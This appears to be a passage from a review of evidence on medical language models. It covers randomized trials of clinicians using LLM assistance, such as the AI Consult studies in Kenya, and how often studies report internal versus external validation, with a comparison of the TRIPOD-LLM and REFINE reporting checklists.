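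*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem with transcripts. Physicians at the clinic saw the same patients as the health workers, then judged the care plans the workers wrote before and after getting a model's help, without knowing which was which. The researchers also compared decisions with the results of laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia, which don't depend on how well the health worker writes.

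### Why a model's score does not predict its user's

Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 75% of cases and a model is right in 90%, with independent errors. In 22.5% of cases the model is right and the clinician is wrong, and in 7.5% it is the other way around. If the clinician accepts the model's answer in a share *a* of the first group and a share *b* of the second:

accuracy with the model = 75% + 22.5% × *a* − 7.5% × *b*

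A clinician who accepts 20% of the model's corrections, whether good or bad, reaches only 78% accuracy. One who accepts 80% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones reaches 91.5%, slightly above the model's own 90%. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a hospital cannot use it to predict which result it will get.

In the 2024 trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4, which is now an old model. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

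Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The result does not rule out a modest benefit.

Later trials were more favorable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* covers 92 physicians who made treatment decisions in five written cases. According to Bokov and colleagues' summary, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration, which gave its opinion either before or after the physician's. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the model alone.

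Users can also accept bad advice. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomized study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), a study of primary care in Africa, the model made harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. Across all encounters, clinicians left their notes unchanged 62% of the time.

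A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, did not settle how much models help clinicians on average. It found ten eligible studies published by June 2025, but only two contributed to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to be informative. Two studies of combined diagnosis and treatment scores showed a gain of 4.9 points, but the prediction interval for a new study ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Documentation improved in quality, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

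### Trials of AI Consult in Kenya

Two large studies have tested AI Consult in live care. The tool runs in the background while a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training, fills in the patient's record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. OpenAI funded the first study, by Korom and colleagues, and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the second, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. Both studies assigned clinicians to the tool at random.

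| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January 30 to April 18 | April 22 to July 16 |
| Penda clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main outcome | Errors in a sample of 5,666 visits, judged from the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% failed, compared with 2.0% without it; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

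In the second study, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favored it. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI Consult group and 9% of the comparison group. If treatment was more likely to fail anyway at clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI Consult group, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

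The adjusted result is still inconclusive because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of notes getting a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so part of this improvement may come from the model's writing. Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever did not differ detectably between the groups.

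Clinicians' responses to the tool may explain part of the gap between good advice and patient outcomes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases.

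In the first study, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the opening month and 13% after Penda sped up the software and began coaching clinicians to act on alerts. The second study added no incentives to use the tool and began four days after the first ended. By then, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. Any who then joined the group without the tool may have kept those habits, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

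Neither study tested the tool at a new organization. GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen Penda's private records in training, but Penda wrote the prompt around its own protocols and adjusted the alert thresholds after watching its own clinicians. The second study added one clinic that the first had left out, but it belonged to the same network. By the step-by-step check for hidden training data, both studies are internal with respect to the prompt, although they are prospective and took place in real care. (The second study lists a May 2025 release of GPT-4o although enrollment began in April, so the model may have changed during the trial.)

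Evidence from other live settings is limited. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, found only four eligible studies published by April 2025. The largest study randomly assigned 2,164 outpatients at two medical centers to nurses working with or without a chatbot. Patients had to repeat questions in 3.2% of cases with the chatbot and 14.4% without it. The developers had built the chatbot for those sites, so this trial did not test transportability either.

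An external trial of AI Consult would put the locked tool into clinics outside Penda's network. Some of its advice might be wrong there, because the prompt is written for Penda's tests, drugs and protocols. If the new clinics rewrote the prompt first, the trial could still show whether the tool helped their clinicians, but not how well Penda's version transfers.

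## How often papers report internal validation, external validation or both

The two studies of AI Consult were large, but neither tested the tool outside Penda's network. Many other papers on medical language models have the same gap, but no review appears to have counted how many papers across the whole field report internal validation, external validation or both. Among reviews of narrower topics that use "external" in roughly its usual sense, the share of studies with an external test ranges from 9% to 43%.

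### Partial counts for language models

*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest share. It reviews systems that combine a language model with explicit rules or a structured map of medical knowledge. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that pull facts such as tumor size from breast cancer pathology reports. Two other reviews include methods besides language models. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* mostly covers older software for reading text. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts every kind of diagnostic AI for rare childhood diseases.

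| Field | Studies | What counted as external | Studies with an external test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models combined with rules | 21 | A test on "independent datasets" | 9 (43%) |
| Rare childhood diseases, all AI | 81 | Validation reported as external | 21 (26%) |
| Breast cancer pathology reports | 9 | The reviewers' label for each study | 1 (11%) |
| Cancer notes, mostly older software | 226 | A test on an external set of documents | 21 (9%) |

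The 43% figure probably overstates how many of the 21 studies tested on clinical material from elsewhere. A dataset can be independent of the development data without containing patient data, and about a third of the studies used public benchmarks, invented cases or other text that did not come from patients. Gorenshtein and colleagues rated all 21 at high risk of bias, mainly because of weak analysis.

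The pathology review covers only nine studies but labels each one separately. Seven had only an internal test, one used a mixture of synthetic and real reports, and one had both an internal and an external test. In that last study, a team at UT Southwestern in Texas developed its system mainly on kidney cancer reports and tested it externally on 53 breast cancer reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The type of cancer and the facts to extract changed along with the source, so even this study cannot show how much performance changes between hospitals.

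In the review of cancer notes, 158 studies had no external test, and the reviewers could not classify another 47. Leaving out the unclear studies raises the share with an external test from 9% to 12%. If all 47 had run one, the share would be 30%. The review's coverage ends in March 2024, and only 41 of its studies used pretrained language models, nearly all of them small BERT-type models. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, which covers 28 studies of radiology reports, gives no figure but likewise found that only a minority reported external validation, and that most took place at a single center.

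Only six of the 81 childhood disease studies used a language model as their main method, so the 26% applies mostly to other kinds of AI.

### Working out how many report both

Zhao and colleagues found internal validation in 76 of their 81 studies and external validation in 21. A study could belong to both groups, and they do not give the overlap, but arithmetic narrows it down. Adding the two counts includes every study with both tests twice, so:

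both = internal + external − total + neither

Between 16 and 21 of the 81 studies (20% to 26%) reported both kinds of validation. At least 16 must have reported both, because the two groups of 76 and 21 studies add up to 16 more than the total. The maximum is 21 because the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group.

If the number of studies with both tests is at its lower limit, 60 studies had only an internal test and five had only an external one. If it is at its upper limit, 55 had only an internal test and five had neither.

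The separate counts for internal and external validation give a good estimate of how many studies did both, because nearly every study in this review reported internal validation. This method works almost as well for *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Clinical Decision Support Systems for Pregnancy Care*, which reports internal validation in 28 studies and external validation in five. Its percentages imply a total of 30 studies, so between three and five did both.

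*Risk prediction models for enteral nutrition feeding intolerance in critically ill patients* is an overview of models that predict which intensive care patients will not tolerate tube feeding. Of the 115 models, 71 had internal validation and 36 had external validation. The two counts add up to less than 115, so the number of models with both could be anything from 0 to 36.

If medical language models resemble the childhood disease studies, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of papers report both internal and external validation. The pathology review suggests a smaller share, but one study in nine is a very rough guide. Either way, only a minority of papers provide the paired scores that show how performance changes between hospitals. Teams that can obtain a second hospital's records may have different resources and experience from other teams, so their results may not be typical.

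### Other medical AI

Reviews of other medical AI also find that few studies have external validation. Of the 32 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer survival prediction* (Javanmard, Zarean Shahraki and colleagues, 2025), 26 had only internal validation, two had only external validation and four had both. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in 40 of 213 studies.

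The table also includes the pregnancy review and three more: *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, on type 2 diabetes; *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*; and *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, on antibiotic-resistant infections.

| Field | Studies | With an external test | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
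| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 21 (12%) | Not given |
| Pregnancy care | 30 | 5 (17%) | 3 to 5 |
| Brain tumor MRI | 213 | 40 (19%) | Not given |
| Breast cancer survival | 32 | 6 (19%) | 4 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 47 | 11 (23%) | At least 8 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 80 | 36 (45%) | Not given |

(The total of 80 for antibiotic resistance is worked out from the review's percentages.)

In most of the fields compared, fewer than one study in four tested its model on outside data. Medical language models do not stand out as much worse than the others, though definitions of external validation differ too much to rank the fields.

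At least eight of the diabetes studies ran both internal and external validation. The reviewers counted only studies that gave directly comparable internal and external figures for the same model. This excludes a paper that ran both tests but reported accuracy on one dataset and AUROC on the other.

Internal tests can be missing too. In the kidney disease review, 136 of the 169 studies had no clearly identifiable holdout set and no external validation. This group probably includes studies that relied on cross-validation alone, so fewer than 136 teams may have tested their models only on the training cases.

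### What researchers test language models on

Much larger reviews have counted tests by the kind of material they used, but have not recorded whether each test was internal or external. Chen and colleagues used a language model to help sort the literature and found 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025.

| Main material | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
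| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials, or about one in 240 of all the studies. At least a quarter of all the studies had sample sizes under 30. How often models beat humans depended strongly on how realistic the task was, so the dominance of exams and simulations affects what the literature as a whole appears to show.

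An earlier review, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covered 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. An even smaller share of these, 5%, used data from real patient care. The most common task, in 44.5% of studies, was assessing medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. Almost all the studies measured accuracy, but only 1.2% measured calibration or uncertainty.

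The rise from 5% to 23% may reflect real progress, since hospitals have had more time to set up secure access to these models. But the two teams searched and sorted the literature differently, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Other selections of papers show higher shares using real hospital data. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% used public benchmarks built from medical exams and 40% used real hospital data. In radiology, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) audited 246 studies published between late November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of these, 102 (41.5%) used real hospital data, 99 (40.2%) used public data and 44 (17.9%) used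 generated data. Radiology departments store large numbers of written reports, which may explain why real data are more common there than in medicine generally.

Using real patient data does not make a validation external. If a model was developed on letters from Hospital A, testing it on held-out letters from the same hospital is internal validation. A test on questions from a new exam board can be external even though it involves no patients.

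Public records are a further complication because a model's training data may already include them. Suh and colleagues raise this concern about open data in general, and the overlap could affect many of the 99 radiology studies that used public material.

An external test on clinical material needs real patient data, which only 1,048 studies in the largest review (about 23%) used, assuming the studies were sorted accurately. The share with an external test is almost certainly lower, because some of those 1,048 must have tested a model on data from the same source that supplied its fine-tuning examples or shaped its prompt.

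### Why the counts disagree

Reviewers disagree about what counts as external validation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* covers 32 studies, nine of which trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. It lists these nine under temporal validation, and a smaller number that tested across hospitals or regions under external validation. A reviewer who also counted testing on a later period as external could more than double the external count for the same 32 studies.

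Some categories are too broad to interpret. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* reports "external or multicenter validation" in 15 records (5.5%), but a study that pools patients from five hospitals and splits them at random is multicenter even though its validation is internal. Alabbad and Alhoshan reported 63%, using a definition that included clinician grading and satisfaction questionnaires.

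Some authors also mislabel their own work. In the antibiotic resistance review, seven of the 80 studies (8.8%) misused "external validation" or "independent". A reviewer who trusted those labels would have counted 43 external tests instead of 36, raising the share from 45% to 54%. According to *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, journal referees could have caught every case by asking when, where and from which population the test data were collected. For a language model, they would also need to ask which cases the team used to write the prompt.

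The denominators also differ, because the tube-feeding overview counts models while most reviews count papers, and one paper can present several models. The overview also combines eight earlier reviews of the same narrow topic, so it may count some models more than once.

A count of papers can miss external tests that other teams published later. Epic developed its first sepsis model, but the best-known external validation came from the University of Michigan. Such a count would record one study without an external test and another without an internal one, although the model had both. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* searched for later papers that cited each original study, to avoid missing such tests. It still counted only tests on past routine records, and it notes that including prospective tests might have raised the share with external validation.

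Fields differ in how easily researchers can get outside data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that a third of intensive care studies included external validation, mostly on public databases. With a public database, a team can run an external test without negotiating with another hospital for data.

Five of the nine breast pathology studies gave a language model instructions without training it for the task, a case that older definitions of validation were not written to cover. In one of these studies, Mayo Clinic researchers ran off-the-shelf models on the clinic's own reports. If they wrote the instructions without trying them on those reports, the test was external by the step-by-step check for hidden training data, because the reports were very unlikely to have influenced the models. Shankar and colleagues do not count it as external, so their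 figure of one in nine may be too low by the definition used for a general model on private records. The figure is still correct as a count of the teams that tested at a second institution.

### Why few papers report both

Sometimes an internal test is impossible. If a hospital applies a vendor's model to its own letters with a prompt written in advance, all the development data belong to the vendor, so the hospital cannot hold out part of them for testing. Few papers report both tests, but a paper that reports only an external test in this situation should not be faulted for that, because it had no internal test to report.

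For teams that do train a model or tune a prompt, the main obstacle to external validation is getting records from other institutions. Hospitals are cautious about releasing clinical notes because they contain names, dates and family details. In the review of cancer notes, 161 of 226 studies (71%) used documents from a single institution. Another 62 used several institutions in one country, and none used documents from more than one country. Only 28 studies (12%) used a public collection or made their own documents public.

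Hospital A could send the model to Hospital B instead of moving Hospital B's letters. Hospital B would then need secure computers, staff who can run the software and an agreement about who may publish the result. Gallifant and colleagues point out that validating language models takes specialized expertise and resources, and they call for investment in infrastructure beyond large academic centers, where most of this capacity presumably is now.

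Labeling takes a lot of work at both sites. People labeled the documents by hand in 181 of the 226 cancer studies (80%), and clinicians at a second hospital would have to label a new batch by the same rules.

Some systems also depend too closely on one kind of document to be tested widely. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, a review of software that fills in disease registries, found most methods difficult to adapt to other settings. For instance, rules written for pathology reports on one kind of pancreatic growth could not extract procedure details from surgical reports. A general language model can take new instructions instead of new rules, but changing its instructions would also make it a different system.

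Incentives probably help explain how often papers report external validation. A team whose model scores well internally risks a worse result by testing it on outside data, and journals that require external validation accept a single favorable external result.

The breast cancer survival studies fit this explanation. Average accuracy was 93.4% in studies with both kinds of validation and 89.2% in studies with internal validation only. An external test does not make a model more accurate, so teams may have been more willing to publish one when it went well. But only four studies had both kinds of validation, and the datasets differed, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Javanmard and colleagues also note that researchers seem to have limited access to large, well-prepared clinical datasets, which would keep external tests rare whatever the incentives.

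Delay may be another reason some papers report only internal validation. An agreement to use a second hospital's data can take months, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model, so the published results could describe a version that is no longer available.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Two checklists for language models would help readers classify a test as internal or external, but neither requires researchers to run an external test. The TRIPOD-LLM checklist by Gallifant and colleagues has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Researchers who use it report the sources of the training, tuning and evaluation data separately, and can answer "unknown". The checklist does not use the terms "internal validation" or "external validation".

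The other is *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026). A panel of specialists voted in two rounds to produce its 44 items, one of which is that researchers should separate internal from external testing.

| What a reader needs to know | TRIPOD-LLM | REFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Sources of training, tuning and evaluation data | Single or multiple sites, with the number and type of institutions |
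| Dates | Oldest and newest text in development and evaluation; last date of training | Model's training cutoff; date the test dataset became public |
| Data behind the prompt | Which data the team used to develop it | How the team divided its data while developing it |
| Separation of test data | Dates, characteristics and size of each split | Confirmation that no test data influenced training, fine-tuning or the prompt |
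| Internal or external | No item | Internal means the same institution, external a different one |

A paper that follows TRIPOD-LLM closely gives readers most of what they need to work out whether its validation was internal or external. Under TRIPOD-LLM, studies with clinical outcomes should also compare important patient characteristics between the development and evaluation data, where available. This is close to the case-mix comparison that Debray and colleagues recommend, and a label of "external" would not provide it. But readers have to classify the validation themselves, and they may disagree.

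REFINE explicitly distinguishes internal from external validation, but only by institution. Under that rule, NYUTron's live test on later patients was internal, because the hospitals were the same. The rule is harder to apply to a general model that no hospital trained. VALID, the Johannesburg study, had no development institution to compare with the test hospital, except that it probably used local records to choose the prompt. The rule does not fit exam questions either, because they come from an exam board rather than a hospital. About two-thirds of the people who developed REFINE worked mainly on AI in radiology, where models more often have a known training hospital.

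The two guidelines also use the word "validation" differently. TRIPOD-LLM asks researchers to state whether a study covers the development, fine-tuning or "validation" of a model. REFINE reserves "validation" for checks that do not involve held-out data and calls the final measurement "testing". It therefore uses "internal testing" for what a medical journal calls internal validation. REFINE also says that a team should run the final test only once and make no design choices in response to it. VALID would not strictly meet that standard, because its researchers reran the models.

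Early evidence on whether radiology researchers follow the checklist is discouraging. Only 68 of the 246 studies (27.6%) gave the exact model version, 88 (35.8%) gave the date they used the model, and 101 (41.1%) printed the full prompt. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the model stayed the same during the test or whether another hospital could repeat the test.

Suh and colleagues compared studies published before and after July 25, 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the only change was a drop in the share of studies with full prompts, from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, because the audit ended five months after TRIPOD-LLM appeared, and many of the later papers were probably finished or under review before it came out.
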